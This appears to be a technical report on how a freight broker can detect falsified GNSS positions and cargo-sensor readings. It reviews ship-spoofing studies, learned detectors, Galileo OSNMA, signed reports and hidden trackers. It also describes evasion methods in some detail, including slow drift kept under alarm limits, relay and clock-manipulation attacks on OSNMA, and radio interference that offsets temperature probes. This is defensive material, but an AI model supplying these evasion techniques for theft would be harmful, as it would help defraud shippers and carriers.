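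The second stage looks for ships that showed false positions together. For each episode, the software draws a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it. Crossings between the lines of different ships suggest a common cause. DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points, then collects crossings into zones, using a radius of 50 km and a minimum of five points. The software excludes ships whose episodes overlap with no other ship's, treating them as having faulty transmitters or falsifying their own positions.

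The search found 31 persistent zones and 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The researchers graded the evidence for each zone, and it is strong for at least 22. Outside reports confirm spoofing in 13 of these, including zones in the Black Sea and off Gaza. The other nine had not been reported before, but each has a distinctive pattern shared by many ships, such as circles or parallel lines. The remaining nine of the 31 zones have weaker patterns and no outside confirmation.

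One of the confirmed zones is relevant to the grounding of the *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its reported track moved onto a false straight line. The grounding immobilised it for more than five weeks. On 21 January 2025, the reported track of the bulk carrier *Charmous* had jumped onto a similar line near Port Sudan. The false tracks there matched the *Antonia*'s latitude to five decimal places, or about one metre. At least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. This is good evidence that the interference began months before the accident, although the researchers found it afterwards in stored data.

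Two checks support the method. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the software flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships and never more than 1%. Raymaker and colleagues also varied the 5 km limit from 2 to 10 km and recovered all 31 zones each time, so the zones do not depend on the exact limit. This does not show that the method catches small shifts. Because no one knows the true position of every ship, the researchers could not measure a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

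The researchers say their rules miss shifts smaller than 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, windows in which fewer than 70% of points are anomalous, and interference that affects only one vessel. They therefore treat their counts as a lower bound. The drift of 1,850 metres an hour would go undetected, and a single jump followed by a smooth false track probably would too.

For freight, the exclusion of single vessels matters most, because a thief normally falsifies one truck. A close parallel in the shipping data is the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned oil tanker that reported false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships in the same corridor reported normally. Raymaker and colleagues explain that such a ship would falsify its position instead of switching off its transmitter because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. A false track deceives distant observers, even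 though people at the port can see the ship. A dishonest driver has the same reason to keep a tracker reporting.

A trucking firm would also have to set each limit again from its own trips. Sixty knots is about 69 miles an hour, which many trucks reporting their true positions exceed, and a truck on a motorway covers 5 km in only three minutes. If a trailer's tracker reported every ten minutes, the seven-minute rule would restart the filter before every report, and the test for deviation would never run.

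### When a whole region's positions go wrong

The two-stage method is more useful against regional interference, which can cause alarm flooding even when nobody intends it. Raymaker and colleagues counted the affected ships in two ways. The strict count includes only ships with 30 minutes in which at least 70% of points were anomalous, while the loose count includes every ship with at least one report that broke a speed, deviation or land rule.

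| Zone | Ships, strict count | Ships, loose count |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico | 13 | 1,196 |
| Panama Canal | 9 | 559 |
| Canary Islands | 7 | 403 |
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 |

On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico jumped at the same time, along north-south and east-west lines. The researchers found the same pattern in public US data, where the strict count gave 10 ships and the loose count gave 634. They suspect a transmitter on the coast or in the air but do not know whose it was. An operator there would have had 92 times as many ships to investigate by raising an alarm for every broken rule as by using the strict rule. In the Black Sea, where interference lasted for days, the ratio was only about 2.5.

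Many of these ships probably did report false positions, though a broker looking for theft would still count these as false alarms. The strict rule removes most of them, but it would also remove the alarm for a theft in which the thief falsified the track for 20 minutes. Grouping alarms by place and time, as the second stage does, would let the dispatcher handle the Gulf event as one incident. An alarm for a theft during the interference would fall into the same group, so the dispatcher would still need to call the drivers of the most valuable loads.

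### What learned detectors have been tested on

Learned detectors for road vehicles and drones usually compare GNSS readings with readings from the vehicle's other sensors. Their published scores are high but depend heavily on which attacks the researchers tried.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest detectors. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model receives four seconds of front-camera video, with the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate written out as text, and classifies the vehicle as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped. A separate step derives the same kind of description from the GNSS track, and the detector raises an alarm if the two disagree. The researchers trained the model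 on driving in Tokyo and tested it in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where traffic drives on the other side of the road.

Aldeen and colleagues altered the recorded coordinates in three ways, fitting the false turns and false movement to real roads. The detector caught every false turn and every case of false movement while the car stood still. It was right in 88% to 93% of cases where the reported position froze while the car moved. The false movement covered only about 20 metres, so the detector can catch a small shift if it makes a stationary car appear to move. They exclude drift that leaves the described behaviour unchanged. For example, on a straight motorway, a false track at 61 miles an hour would have the same description as the true one at 60.

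*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector aimed particularly at slow drift. A neural network predicts each movement from speed and heading, and the detector compares the prediction with the movement GPS reports. A fixed limit of 1.79 metres, the largest error in clean data, catches big shifts. A modified DBSCAN catches smaller ones by flagging errors more than five standard deviations from the running average. The detector updates that average from readings it has not flagged, which could let a patient attacker corrupt the average.

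The test added 101 steps of 1.41 metres to recorded drives, for a total of about 141 metres. Each step is under the fixed limit, and the adaptive limit detected the attacks with a reported sensitivity of 100%. The system makes a prediction every ten samples, at 100 samples a second. If each step corresponds to one prediction, the false track moves away from the true one at about 14 metres a second, about 28 times as fast as the drift calculated earlier. Mohammadi and colleagues do not report the detection delay, so we don't know how far the track had moved before the alarm. Their figures also contain an error. They give an accuracy of 98.38%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity (the share of genuine readings that pass) of 99.18%, but accuracy cannot be lower than both sensitivity and specificity.

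*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies Bayesian change-point detection to drones. After each reading, the algorithm calculates how probable it is that the data have followed the same pattern for one step, two steps, and so on. It raises an alarm when the most probable run becomes short, which suggests that the pattern has just changed. The readings are scores from the drone's navigation software that estimate how well the flight is going. In simulation, an attacker gradually moved the reported position to a false point over 50 time steps. The method had near-perfect accuracy over 20 test flights. An autoencoder produced more false alarms, while a statistical change test and limits on signal features missed more attacks.

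A freight broker has no such score for a human driver. Even if it had one, the result might not apply to freight, because the simulated attack made the drone appear to move away from its goal. A thief would make the trailer appear to be progressing normally towards Denver, so the score would presumably look normal too. Panda and Guo show their results in a chart and don't give a number for the delay.

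Some older papers report how long detectors take to raise an alarm. In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) transmitted counterfeit GPS signals to a rover one-tenth the size of a truck. Their best model, trained on examples of both normal driving and attacks, raised an alarm after 10 seconds, while the rover's own Kalman-based check took 23. But the attack was crude, making a rover with a normal top speed of about 2.5 metres a second appear to reach 80. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared three detectors on a common set of attacks, using a camera and a detailed map to measure the car's distance from the lane markings.

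The table below uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only when both do.

| Work | Attack in the test | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldeen and colleagues | False turns, frozen positions, false movement while stopped | F1 94–95% | 65–73 ms of computing per 4-second window |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 101 steps of 1.41 m | Accuracy 98.4% | Not reported |
| Panda and Guo | Drift of a simulated drone over 50 time steps | Near-perfect accuracy, shown as a chart | No figure |
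| Abrar and colleagues | Real counterfeit signals, large jumps | Average F1 94.4% | 10 s |
| Chen and colleagues, neural network | Constant offset | F1 99% | 0 s |
| The same network | Growing drift | F1 94% | 0.6 s |
| The same study, cumulative sum | Growing drift | F1 79% | 0.9 s |
| The same study, isolation forest | Growing drift | F1 91% | 0.8 s |

All three of Chen and colleagues' detectors did worse on drift than on a constant offset. The cumulative sum detector's F1, for example, fell from 88% to 79%. The drift grew exponentially and soon became large enough to catch, so a steady drift would probably have been harder to detect. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting GPS Location Spoofing Attacks*, by Filippou, Achilleos and colleagues, tests only constant offsets. Its detectors were trained only on normal data and scored more than 98% on simulated offsets of 5 to 9 metres, with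 help from a second position estimate based on radio networks.

Nearly all of these systems need data that a trailer's tracker does not send, such as video, wheel speed or a second position estimate. The tests also used cars, a small rover and a simulated drone, usually with many readings a second. A detector that receives one position every five minutes has much less data, and none of these scores predicts how it would perform.

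### Attackers who know the detector

Published attacks adapted to a particular learned spoofing detector seem to be rare. None of the tests above used an attacker who knows the trained detector's model and adjusts the false track to keep the score just under the threshold. Chen and colleagues' growing drift comes closest, since it follows a strategy meant to evade detection, but they did not tune it to their three detectors. Aldeen and colleagues cite two attacks, FusionRipper (2020) and Ghost Navigator (2025), that exploit weaknesses in the vehicle's software for combining GNSS with other sensors, not in a trained detector. The scarcity of published attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since the search for false road routes shows that an informed attacker can defeat an untrained check.

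A broker can run a basic version of the missing test on stored data. The broker takes honest trips that the detector has not trained on, adds a steady drift to the coordinates, and increases the rate until the alarm sounds. This gives the largest shift in metres that goes undetected in an hour, and how long the alarm takes to sound at higher rates. The broker can then try one jump followed by a smooth track, a route copied from another trip, and gaps of different lengths. If the table of attackers shows that the same person could also change wheel speed or the driver's phone position, the test should change those fields to match. Altering the coordinates reproduces what the detector would receive if a thief replaced the tracker's messages or edited the stored track. It cannot show how a receiver behaves while counterfeit signals take it over, a process that took about four to seven seconds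 in Abrar and colleagues' experiments.

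## Choosing checks on position data

The drift test on stored trips measures how far a thief could shift the Salinas trailer's reported position without triggering an alarm. Reducing that distance usually takes information that the thief cannot change. The broker can get it from the satellite signals as they reach the receiver, the navigation messages those signals carry, the tracker's report to the server, and other sources that indicate where the trailer is. Checks on the first three cannot detect that a driver has moved the tracker to another vehicle, because its signals, messages and reports are all still genuine. Detecting that requires a source that stayed with the trailer.

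### Checks inside the receiver

A GNSS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time to a distance. For satellite $j$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_j = \lVert x_r - x_j \rVert + c\,b$$

where $x_r$ is the receiver's position, $x_j$ the satellite's position, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Counterfeit signals change the measured distances, but they usually have side effects that a receiver can also measure.

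Spoofing normally adds radio energy at the antenna because genuine signals are so weak. *Leveraging machine learning for the detection of structured interference* (Nabi, 2024) gives their power as about −160 dBW, or $10^{-16}$ watts. Automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts the receiver's amplifier, responds to the extra energy by reducing the amplification. The receiver also reports each signal's strength relative to the background noise. If amplification and relative strength both fall, the likely cause is jamming. If amplification falls while relative strength holds steady or rises, the likely cause is spoofing. If only relative strength falls, something such as a bridge is usually blocking the sky.

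This check takes almost no extra work if the receiver already reports both values, but it can miss an attacker who closely matches the power of the genuine signals. Checking signal strength alone also causes false alarms where buildings reflect the signals or the satellites are low in the sky.

The clock error $b$ provides another check, because it should change smoothly. A sudden change of one microsecond shifts every measured distance by about 300 metres. Such a jump can expose counterfeit signals whose timing is slightly off, but an attacker can avoid it by synchronising them with the real ones. The check also depends on the quality of the receiver's oscillator, since a cheap one drifts even without an attack.

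A signal's direction of arrival is harder to fake. A receiver with several antennas can detect whether signals come from across the sky, as genuine ones do, or from a single transmitter. To defeat this check, an attacker would need several synchronised transmitters in different places, which Nabi says nobody has yet used because of the complexity. The check needs extra antennas and electronics to synchronise them, which fit on a trailer roof but not in a phone.

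In *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations*, Li, Villa and colleagues (2025) tried to get similar information from one antenna by tilting it 45 degrees to each side. Outdoors, some satellites' signals became stronger and others weaker as the antenna tilted from left to right. The counterfeit signals were strongest when the antenna was flat. Li and colleagues attribute this to the antenna facing the transmitter, but they also report feeding the signals into the receiver through a cable, in which case tilting the antenna should have had no effect. The method is meant for aircraft, which bank in turns. A trailer stays nearly level, so the method would be of little use to the broker even if a better test confirmed that it works.

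A manufacturer can also train a model on measurements from inside the receiver. Nabi used the outputs of the correlators, the circuits that compare an incoming signal with the expected code, to detect a difficult attack. The attacker estimates the unpredictable parts of an authenticated signal as they arrive and rebroadcasts them. The two best models had a mean F1 of 94%. But all the data came from one recorded scenario, which Nabi split at random for training and testing, so the score may be lower on a different attack or receiver.

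Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025), in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, trained neural networks on the measured distances $\rho_j$ instead. They simulated more than 67,000 flights. The best network misclassified 0.16% of time steps and missed about 0.5% of the spoofed ones. Even the slowest simulated attack moved the position at roughly a metre a second, about twice as fast as the drift calculated for the truck. Zelinka and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real signals.

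### What a driver's phone exposes

The broker also tracks the driver's phone, which offers fewer of these measurements than a dedicated receiver. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences that would work on phones sold today. It concentrates on Android, which has let apps read some of the receiver's raw measurements since 2016.

| Measurement | Can an Android app read it? | Main difficulty |
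|---|---|---|
| Gain control | Yes | Phone models report it in different ways |
| Signal strength | Yes | Buildings and obstructions also change it |
| Distances to satellites, and their rate of change | Yes | A careful attacker keeps them consistent |
| Clock error | Yes | Phones have cheap oscillators |
| Second frequency band | On some models | The receiver may depend on the first band to find it |
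| Navigation messages | On few models, and mostly GPS only | Galileo messages usually stay inside the chip |
| Direction of arrival | No | Phones have no antenna array |
| Correlator outputs and raw signal samples | No | Manufacturers do not release them |

Gain control is less useful than it appears in the table. Phones differ in whether the reported value rises or falls when the amplification falls, and in whether that value is absolute or relative. A broker whose carriers use hundreds of phone models would have to set a separate limit for each model.

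Comparing the satellites' signal strengths avoids much of this problem. Spoofed signals from one transmitter follow the same path to the phone, so their strengths tend to rise and fall together, whereas genuine signals vary more independently. An app can calculate the correlation between each pair of satellites over a few seconds. A high correlation suggests spoofing and indicates which signals are suspect. There is less experimental evidence for this check than for gain control. It also needs testing on the road, because a truck driving through a tunnel might produce a similar pattern.

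A second frequency band gives limited protection against spoofing because many phone chips use the older band, L1, to find signals in the newer one, L5. If counterfeit signals capture L1, the chip may lose the genuine L5 signals too. Argo and colleagues describe a chip that tracks L5 independently and kept its true position during real spoofing in Haifa, Israel, but the chip's designers reported this result.

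Spoofing can make phones report false positions. In an early experiment, three phone models mostly lost their satellite position or kept reporting the right one. The same team then tested 18 models, placed the false position 12 km away instead of 144 km, and jammed the genuine signals first. Far more of the phones reported the false position. A broker should therefore be wary of a claim that a phone "resists spoofing" if it rests on one kind of attack.

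Android has no built-in defence against counterfeit signals, and none of the methods in the survey can restore a trustworthy position. Most can only warn that something is wrong, and a few can identify the suspect satellites. After a warning, the dispatcher still has to locate the truck by other means.

### Galileo's signed messages

Every satellite broadcasts a navigation message that gives its orbit and clock settings. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, now lets receivers check that these messages are genuine. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), works by releasing each key after the data it protects.

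A satellite broadcasts its navigation data in one 30-second block. In the next block it sends a tag, a short code computed from those data with a secret key, and in the third it sends the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and accepts the data if the result matches the tag it received. To sign false data in time, an attacker would need the key before the satellite releases it. The first check takes about 90 seconds because it needs all three blocks.

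The keys form a chain:

$$K_i = H(K_{i+1})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Galileo releases the keys in order of increasing $i$. A receiver can hash a new key back to one it already trusts, but nobody can work out the next key from the earlier ones. An ordinary digital signature protects the first key in the chain. The receiver must verify at least 40 bits of tag for each set of data, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

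Once Galileo has released a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags for old data. The receiver therefore also has to reject messages that are out of date:

$$|t_{\text{local}} - t_{\text{signal}}| < B$$

The limit $B$ depends on the receiver but is typically 30 seconds. Receivers with poorer clocks can use a second type of tag, whose key comes five minutes later. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets a target of newly authenticated data every 30 seconds for normal receivers and every 240 seconds for those with poorer clocks.

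OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Its first required use is in smart tachographs, which record truck and bus drivers' hours in the European Union. ESPORG (2023), a truck-parking association, said that manufacturers could install transitional models without the full function until five months after the service began. That period ended on 24 December 2025, according to the telematics firm Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026). According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must now have a tachograph with OSNMA, and one chip maker has built OSNMA into hardware for asset trackers.

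This covers only part of freight transport. The tachograph is in the tractor, so it doesn't protect a tracker on the trailer. The rule excludes trucks that were already on the road and doesn't apply in the United States. GPS messages remain unsigned, although the EU plans to broadcast authentication data for them through Galileo. A receiver that combines both systems could therefore check its Galileo messages and still calculate a false position from counterfeit GPS signals.

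### Why replayed signals still work

OSNMA authenticates a message's contents but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. If an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them near the victim, the messages and tags are still valid, but the victim's receiver calculates the position of the recording antenna. The EU's space agency, EUSPA, says in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the service makes signals unpredictable and difficult to replay. OSNMA's time check stops ordinary recordings because they are too old, but an attacker who relays the signals fast enough can pass it. Researchers have deceived an OSNMA receiver with a delay of less than 30 seconds.

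In the Salinas example, a relay would require a second vehicle to drive to Denver, recording and transmitting signals for the whole trip. A dishonest driver could get the same result by putting the tracker in that vehicle. Relays are therefore a bigger concern when the thief cannot reach the tracker.

The receiver's own clock is another weak point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, point out that the time check compares the receiver's clock with the time in the signal, so it passes if both are wrong by the same amount. By changing the clock to match old signals, they got two commercial receivers and two software-based ones to accept a false position as authenticated, without breaking the cryptography. The attack works only if the attacker can change the clock, for instance because the receiver takes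 its time from an unprotected network source.

A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring an authenticated time source and restricting who may set the clock. The tracking server can also help detect these forged signals, which have to carry a past time because future keys are still secret. If the tracker stamps its reports with satellite time, the server would receive a "live" position dated hours or days ago. Trackers that store reports while out of coverage also send old timestamps, but those reports arrive in a batch and the delay ends when the connection returns.

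The EU does not certify OSNMA receivers and leaves correct implementation to manufacturers. The broker should therefore ask the tracker's maker what happens when authentication fails. The device might reject the position, mark it as unverified, or keep using GPS without reporting the failure. The broker should also ask how the tracker receives new public keys, since a trailer may stay in service for many years.

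The planned Signal Authentication Service will protect the distance measurements as well as the data. Until receivers support it, a successful OSNMA check is good evidence that the message came from Galileo, but weaker evidence that the trailer is at the reported position.

### Signing the report and checking the device

After the receiver calculates a position, the tracker sends it to a server. A thief who can replace that message has no need for radio equipment. To prevent this, the tracker can keep a secret key in a protected chip and sign each report:

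$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{key}}(\text{device number},\ \text{counter},\ \text{time},\ \text{position})$$

The server checks the signature $\sigma$ with the matching public key. The signature covers the position, so nobody can alter it in transit without the server detecting it. It also covers a counter that increases with every report, which lets the server reject copies of old reports and notice missing ones. The same method works for cargo-sensor readings. Signing takes little computation, but the manufacturer has to install a separate key in every device and be able to revoke it if the device goes missing.

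A device can sign a false position if its software supplies one. On a phone, a driver can install an app that supplies a false position without any counterfeit signals. Android marks such positions with a mock-location flag, and the tracking app should send that flag with every report. Someone with full control of the phone may be able to remove the flag, so the app should also use the phone's protected hardware to confirm that the operating system and the app are unmodified. On a dedicated tracker, the equivalent measures are software that starts only if the manufacturer has signed it and a switch that triggers a report when someone opens the case or removes the device from its mount.

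These measures protect a position report only after it leaves the receiver, so a false position from a spoofed receiver still gets a valid signature. Signatures also don't stop a thief with the carrier's fleet login from assigning another trailer's tracker to the load. To detect edits by an insider at the tracking firm, the broker needs the original signed reports, because the track on the firm's website doesn't include the device's signatures.

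### How a second source limits slow drift

A second source of position sets a limit on the false offset that no longer grows with time. Let $p$ be the trailer's true position, $g$ the position from GNSS and $s$ the position from the second source. The server raises an alarm when $g$ and $s$ are more than $D$ apart. If no alarm sounds, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert g-p \rVert \le \lVert g-s \rVert + \lVert s-p \rVert \le D + e$$

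where $e$ is the second source's error at that moment.

GNSSAlarm, an Android app from the University of Colorado Boulder described by Argo and colleagues, compares the GNSS position with one from mobile networks and Wi-Fi and allows them to differ by up to 200 metres. If the second position is also accurate to 200 metres, an attacker could briefly shift the GNSS position by up to 400 metres while the second position is wrong in the same direction. But a lasting shift has to pass every comparison, including those made when the second position is almost exact, so it cannot stay much above 200 metres, however slowly the attacker introduces it.

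Suppose the false track gains 5 metres on the truck with every ten-second report. It is 200 metres ahead after 40 reports, or just under seven minutes, and the alarm should sound soon afterwards. The cumulative-sum test alone let a similar drift reach more than 10 km in six hours. A 200-metre offset is too small to hide a trip to Nevada, but it could still hide which of two neighbouring yards the trailer is in.

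The result depends mainly on the attacker being unable to alter both sources. It also assumes that the second source's errors change as the truck moves. A parked trailer may receive signals from the same masts and Wi-Fi stations all night, with the same error each time, so the limit on the offset could be nearer 400 metres. If the second source reports only every ten minutes, a larger offset can go undetected for up to ten minutes. If the second source is accurate only to 2 km, the broker must raise $D$ to about 2 km to avoid constant false alarms, which also raises the limit on the offset.

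### Mobile networks and Wi-Fi

A phone or tracker can estimate its position from cellular and Wi-Fi signals, even when counterfeit signals have taken over its GNSS receiver. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) tests how well such estimates expose spoofing. The detector fits a smooth path to the last 15 positions from each source, estimates how uncertain each path is, and combines the paths. An anomaly detector trained only on honest data then scores the difference between the combined position and the GNSS position. When the score is too high, the system leaves that GNSS position out of later calculations so that it doesn't bias later predictions, as it would in an ordinary Kalman filter.

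Liu and Papadimitratos used two datasets. The first consisted of city drives with simulated attacks and simulated network positions. The second came from four Android phones in a car at Jammertest 2024, an event in a Norwegian village where organisers transmit real interference. The researchers counted a GNSS position as attacked if it was more than 10 metres from the true position.

With network positions alone, the detector caught 81–96% of the false positions in the simulated data, at false-alarm rates of 5–15%. On the phones it caught only 36–54% at the same rates, about the same as a simpler method that measures the distance between the GNSS and network positions. Network positions in the village were noisy and often arrived only every three to ten seconds. Many of the false positions it missed came from long stretches with no network position. A truck crossing the Nevada desert would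 probably have conditions more like the village than the simulated city.

Adding the phones' motion sensors improved detection by up to 32% in the village but by no more than 7% in the simulated city, where the network positions were already good. The motion sensors helped most when the false position moved away quickly and did little against subtle changes.

These rates apply to single positions, so both detections and false alarms add up over a long trip. A thief has to falsify positions for hours, which gives a detector that catches a third of them many chances to raise an alarm. But a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 864 false alarms on the 17,280 positions of the Salinas trip. If the broker waited for three alarms in a row, and errors were independent, there would be about two false alarms. The true figure would be higher because real errors come in clusters, as when a valley with poor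 coverage affects every report sent from it. Liu and Papadimitratos did not test rules based on successive alarms.

The network estimate also gives the dispatcher a place to start looking. In the Norwegian data, the false GNSS positions were a median of 170 metres from the true position, compared with 31 metres for the detector's network-only estimates. The worst fifth of these estimates were still off by more than 260 metres.

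Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker falsifies only GNSS and does not control the phone. That assumption fails if the attacker is the driver, because a driver who has modified the phone may be able to change both the GNSS position and the network position that the tracking app reports. A position that the mobile operator calculates from its own masts avoids this problem, because it doesn't pass through the phone's software. But any network position only locates the phone, so it doesn't help if the phone is in someone else's car.

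### Motion sensors, maps and cameras

Radio signals cannot change what inertial sensors measure. Comparing reported positions with these measurements quickly reveals a sudden jump, but the sensors' errors grow with time. A constant error $a$ in measured acceleration becomes a position error of $\tfrac12 a t^2$ after time $t$. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The sensors can therefore check the last few seconds of a track or estimate position through a short tunnel, but they cannot establish where a trailer is after an hour.

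Aldeen and colleagues cite an inertial monitor that adds up small discrepancies and can detect centimetre-level deviations within 60 seconds. A trailer tracker would presumably need sensors of similar quality to match it. Phones have much poorer sensors and also move about in the cab. Argo and colleagues report a detector that worked on three phones under strong counterfeit signals, but its score also rose when genuine signals were weak or reflected.

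An odometer's error grows with distance instead of time. After six hours, a truck driven at 60 miles an hour has covered 360 miles, while a false track at 61 shows 366. The difference is 1.7%, and tyre wear can cause a similar error. An odometer check would miss that drift, but it would detect a truck that stopped after 300 miles while its track continued for another 900. An odometer doesn't record direction, so the road to Denver and another road of the same length would give the same reading.

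Maps are cheap to check against, and they expose positions in lakes or fields, but not a false route that follows real roads.

Equipment at a known location can occasionally provide a vehicle's position without relying on GNSS. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, propose roadside units that broadcast their own location so that passing vehicles can work out theirs. An isolation forest scores the disagreement between this position and GPS, and a motion model estimates positions between units. A freight broker cannot install units along a motorway, but a toll record or a gate camera that reads the trailer's number serves the same purpose, as long as the broker receives the record directly from whoever runs the gate.

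Cameras on the truck can also reveal a false position, either by comparing the scene with a map or by recognising turns and stops. Aldeen and colleagues note that map comparison requires expensive, frequently updated maps and is less reliable when the light, weather or season changes. Methods that track movement from one image to the next need no prior map, but their errors build up over long trips. For a broker, a single picture of a road sign may be more useful than either method, if the camera sends it directly and the driver cannot choose it.

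### Hidden trackers and neighbouring vehicles

A second tracker hidden in the cargo can reveal that the driver has moved the first one to another vehicle, which the other checks all miss, because the two tracks then separate. While both trackers stay with the trailer, their true positions differ by no more than its length, about 16 metres. The server has to compare positions from the same moment, because a ten-second mismatch at motorway speed adds about 270 metres to the measured distance between them.

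The two trackers should not share weaknesses. Counterfeit signals strong enough to deceive one GNSS receiver could deceive another a few metres away, and the two would agree on a false position. The hidden unit should therefore also report the mobile masts and Wi-Fi access points around it. This also helps inside a metal trailer, where satellite signals may be too weak to use. The hidden unit should come from a different tracking firm and have a login that the carrier does not hold, because otherwise one stolen password would let a thief edit both tracks.

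Thieves search trailers for trackers, and a jammer that covers mobile frequencies could block both units' signals. The server should treat the simultaneous loss of both signals as more serious than the loss of one. The broker must also avoid telling the carrier where the hidden unit is, since the carrier may be an impostor.

Comparing signals across neighbouring vehicles detects regional interference but, like the clustering of false tracks across ships, tends to miss a thief who falsifies one truck's position. If many nearby phones lose signal strength at once, the cause is probably interference, whereas a loss on one phone is more likely an obstruction. The method needs many participating devices in the same area. Argo and colleagues rate it the least mature approach they reviewed, and in one test it mistook several people walking into a building for jamming.

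### Choosing for two loads

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain control with signal strength | Crude counterfeit signals, jamming | Signals of carefully matched power | Software, and limits for each model |
| Clock behaviour | Badly timed counterfeit signals | Synchronised signals | A stable oscillator |
| Direction of arrival | Signals from one transmitter | Several coordinated transmitters | Extra antennas |
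| OSNMA | Forged Galileo messages | Fast relays, unsigned GPS | A compatible receiver, current keys, a trusted clock |
| Signed reports and device checks | Altered reports, false-location apps | A deceived receiver, a reassigned tracker | A protected key in each device |
| Inertial sensors | Sudden jumps, false stops | Slow drift | Good sensors, frequent readings |
| Odometer | Large differences in distance | Direction, drift of 1–2% | Data from the vehicle |
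| Mobile networks and Wi-Fi | Lasting offsets above the limit | Smaller offsets, areas without coverage | A second position for each report |
| Maps | Positions off the road | False routes on real roads | Map data |
| Cameras | False turns and stops | Drift along a straight road | A camera and more computing |
| Hidden second tracker | Most false tracks, including a moved tracker | A thief who finds or silences it | A second device and a separate login |
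| Neighbouring vehicles | Interference across an area | Falsification of one truck | Many trackers nearby |

The broker tracks the salad by phone, so radio spoofing is much less likely than a false-location app, a phone left in another car or a hijacked carrier account. The broker should start by rejecting positions with the mock-location flag and checking that the phone's software is unmodified. It should then compare the GNSS and network positions, with a limit of 200 metres in towns and a wider one in open country, and call the driver only after several disagreements in a row. Both steps need only software. Setting separate gain-control limits for each phone model would take much more work and address radio spoofing, the less likely attack.

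Neither step detects a phone in the wrong vehicle. To catch that, the broker should ask the trucking company for the trailer's track or the tractor's electronic logging device record, and compare it with the phone's track. The logging device is accurate only to about a mile, but a limit of two miles between the two positions is enough to show that the truck has left for Nevada. The trailer's track is better evidence if the driver might hand the trailer to a second tractor. But if a thief controls the carrier's account, all these records may come from the thief, so the broker has to confirm the carrier's identity before pickup.

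A trailer carrying a $10 million server rack justifies buying checks in a different order, starting with a hidden, shipper-owned tracker that reports network positions through a separate account. When such a rack was stolen this year, a hidden tracker that stayed with the cargo would have contradicted the false track, however the thief produced it.

Signed reports should come next, because they also protect the hidden unit's messages. OSNMA and gain-control monitoring are worth having if the tracker's chip already supports them, and a second antenna is worth considering for trailers that carry such loads every week. If this trailer's two trackers disagree or both stop reporting, the system should alert a person within minutes. That person should call the driver on a number obtained before the trip and, if nobody answers, ask the police to check the hidden tracker's last position.

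## Protecting temperature, door and engine readings

The broker can check the Salinas trailer's position against mobile masts or a toll record, but only the trailer's own sensors measure the temperature of the salad. These few sensors often share a controller and a modem. Someone who gains access to the shared hardware can falsify several readings at once and keep them consistent with one another, which is the property a reconstruction model checks.

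### From the probe to the server

The simplest way to falsify a reading is to change what the sensor detects without altering the equipment. A driver can put the temperature probe in a box of ice and switch off the refrigeration unit to save fuel, or hold the door switch closed while accomplices unload. The sensors still work correctly, so tests of the electronics or the messages find no fault. Other readings may still reveal the deception, because a unit that really held 1 °C for two days would have added engine hours and burned fuel.

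An attacker can also shift a reading by radio. A temperature probe produces a tiny voltage, which an amplifier boosts before a chip converts it to a number. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, showed that a radio signal picked up by the wiring can make the amplifier add a steady voltage of its own. The reported temperature becomes

$$x = x_{\text{true}} + b$$

where the offset $b$ grows with the radio power that reaches the circuit and can be positive or negative. Because $b$ is steady, the reading doesn't look noisy.

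From less than two metres away, researchers made an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C or let it cool to 29 °C without setting off a temperature alarm. The incubator was using the false reading to control its heater. A refrigeration unit that relied on a falsely low reading would presumably stop cooling too early, and its log would show the set point while the cargo warmed.

These experiments did not include a trailer. The attacker also has to watch the victim's display at first to tune the signal, which is easier for a driver than for a stranger at a truck stop. But metal walls do not fully block the interference, which entered two metal-clad laboratory devices through gaps between panels or around the controls. In the broker's table of attackers, an outsider had no access to the temperature while the doors stay shut. That cell should now read "sensor: radio interference at close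 range, untested on trailers".

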